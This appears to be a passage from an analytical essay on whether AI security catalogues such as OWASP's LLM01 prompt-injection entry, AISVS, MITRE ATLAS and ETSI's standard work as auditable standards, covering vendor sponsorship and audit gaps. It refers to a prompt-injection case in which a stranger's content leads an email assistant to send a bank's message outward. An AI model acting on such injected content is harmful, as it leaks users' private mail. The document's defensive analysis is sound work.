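| Document | Typical item | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 3.2.1 | Someone other than the author reviews each code change | A sample of recent changes and the records of their review |
| OWASP's LLM01:2025 | Give the model the least access it needs | Nothing definite until someone decides what access the task needs |
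| AISVS 1.0 | An agent's identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule | The schedule and the dates of recent rotations |

LLM01's item is probably the most valuable of the three against prompt injection, but also the hardest to audit. An assessor can confirm in ten minutes that credentials change every month, but has to understand the business to decide whether an assistant needs to send email. A company that prefers easily checked requirements may therefore be less protected.

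ATLAS has even less to pass or fail, because a technique describes what attackers do. The UK guide may still raise expectations too high. Sotiropoulos refers readers to ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the AI Exchange for "complete taxonomies" of threats, although MITRE does not claim that its catalogue is complete. An auditor who took the phrase literally could conclude that a team had considered every attack if it had considered every ATLAS technique.

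### The sponsors and the boxes

Companies that sell defences help pay for OWASP's project and help write its documents. In September 2026, the project announced four security vendors as sponsors, with F5 and WitnessAI at gold level and Evoke Security and Mondoo at silver. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, said it was proud to contribute to the Top 10. In the same announcement, Shankar Krishnan of PromptArmor praised the project's resources because they "set the industry standard for secure AI". A vendor benefits when customers believe that, particularly if it claims that its product covers the list.

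OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products. The project therefore describes the risks, takes money from companies that sell protection and helps buyers find their products. Its published material shows no sign that a sponsor bought a ranking or a favourable sentence, but influence could be subtler, because people who work on filters will tend to think of filters when asked for countermeasures.

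The 2026 edition gives some reason for confidence. Its main advice is to limit what a fooled model can do, which a company that sold only input filters would probably not have chosen as the message. But that advice suits vendors of controls for agents much better, and WitnessAI's chief executive used the September announcement to praise a new standard for such controls that had just been donated to the project. A developer can avoid the problem by starting with free measures, such as removing the send function.

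The more practical danger is that companies will work through the measures without limiting the model's access. A company could do this by following Rempe's advice under LLM01, which recommends input checks, monitoring, layered defences, simulated attacks and access control for the interfaces where people enter prompts. None of these directly limits what the model can do once an injection succeeds. Her advice to restrict a system to bounded tasks and pre-approved capabilities appears five entries later, under Excessive Agency.

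A supplier could therefore answer yes to every question about LLM01 even if its email assistant could write to any address. OWASP's own entry does include least privilege, but people omit it when they summarise the entry and then treat the summary as complete. The UK guide has a similar weakness, because its example of secure coding for a chatbot is input validation "to mitigate prompt injections", which is one of the less reliable defences.

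In the payment card industry, passing an audit has not guaranteed security. Out-Law News reports that the US supermarket chain Hannaford Bros. passed its PCI audit before attackers stole 4.2 million card numbers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud and a class action. One breach doesn't prove that the audits were useless, since companies that failed them may have fared worse. The PCI Council had warned that installing a firewall with the recommended capabilities was not enough to ensure compliance.

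### Open review, quick revision and a testable companion

Supporters of the catalogues can answer some of these objections. Anyone can propose a change to OWASP's list on GitHub, where others can read and dispute it, so a self-interested edit is easier to catch than it would be in a closed committee. Influence is still unequal, because a vendor can pay an employee to attend a year of meetings that an unpaid volunteer may not have time for.

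OWASP has also revised the list quickly, with four releases between August 2023 and August 2026, though each revision makes it easier for companies to cite the wrong edition. Formal bodies can also move quickly. ETSI turned its April 2025 technical specification into a European Standard in eight months, partly because the UK government had already written most of the content.

AISVS answers the complaint that nobody can pass or fail the Top 10. OWASP has released version 1.0 as a stable edition, with a minor update in development. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters and describes its own role as supplying detailed controls for risks that the Top 10 lists make people aware of. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels:

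- **Level 1** is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- **Level 2** is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. OWASP says most production systems should aim at least this high.
- **Level 3** is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers.

The email assistant would need Level 2, since it reads personal mail. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard describes several requirements relevant to the stranger's attack, including human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation, and screening of tool output for indirect prompt injection before the model reads it. Human approval would protect the bank's message if the company counts sending it to a stranger as high-impact and the user reads the confirmation.

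A tester can confirm that an application meets the screening requirement by screening everything a tool returns, but not that the screen will detect future attacks. Similarly, rotating an agent's credentials makes a stolen token expire sooner, but the stranger didn't need to steal one because the assistant sent the message using its own valid credentials.

Beard concludes that AI security is "becoming measurable". This is true of whether controls are in place, but less true of whether they work against a persistent attacker. He works for LRQA, which sells penetration tests and other assurance services, so his employer would gain if customers adopted AISVS. OWASP is more cautious in its research notes, which list unsolved questions and rate the maturity of available tools for each requirement.

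AISVS has "standard" in its name, but it is a community document like the Top 10, and a company has to meet it only if a customer or regulator requires it. OWASP recommends using it to evaluate suppliers, but the number of buyers who do so is unknown.

### When to use them as standards

Practitioners can reasonably treat the catalogues as standards for terminology and minimum knowledge. A company can expect every developer of its email assistant to know what LLM01 describes, and every analyst to record an indirect injection under the same ATLAS number. It can also use both catalogues to plan tests and to ask suppliers which attacks they have considered. In each case, people benefit from using the same document as everyone else, and gaps in it do little harm.

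Treating these catalogues as a standard of protection is misleading. "Compliant with LLM01" has no agreed meaning, and a contract that required it would help the customer little after a leak, because the supplier could point to a filter and a training course. ETSI's standard offers a better model. It requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and to assess the risk of those permissions, so someone must justify giving the system a send function.

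A customer could make the contract even more exact by requiring the application's own code to block mail to addresses outside the company, and the supplier to demonstrate this by submitting the forbidden call directly. The contract could then cite LLM01:2026 to identify the attack that the restriction is meant to contain.
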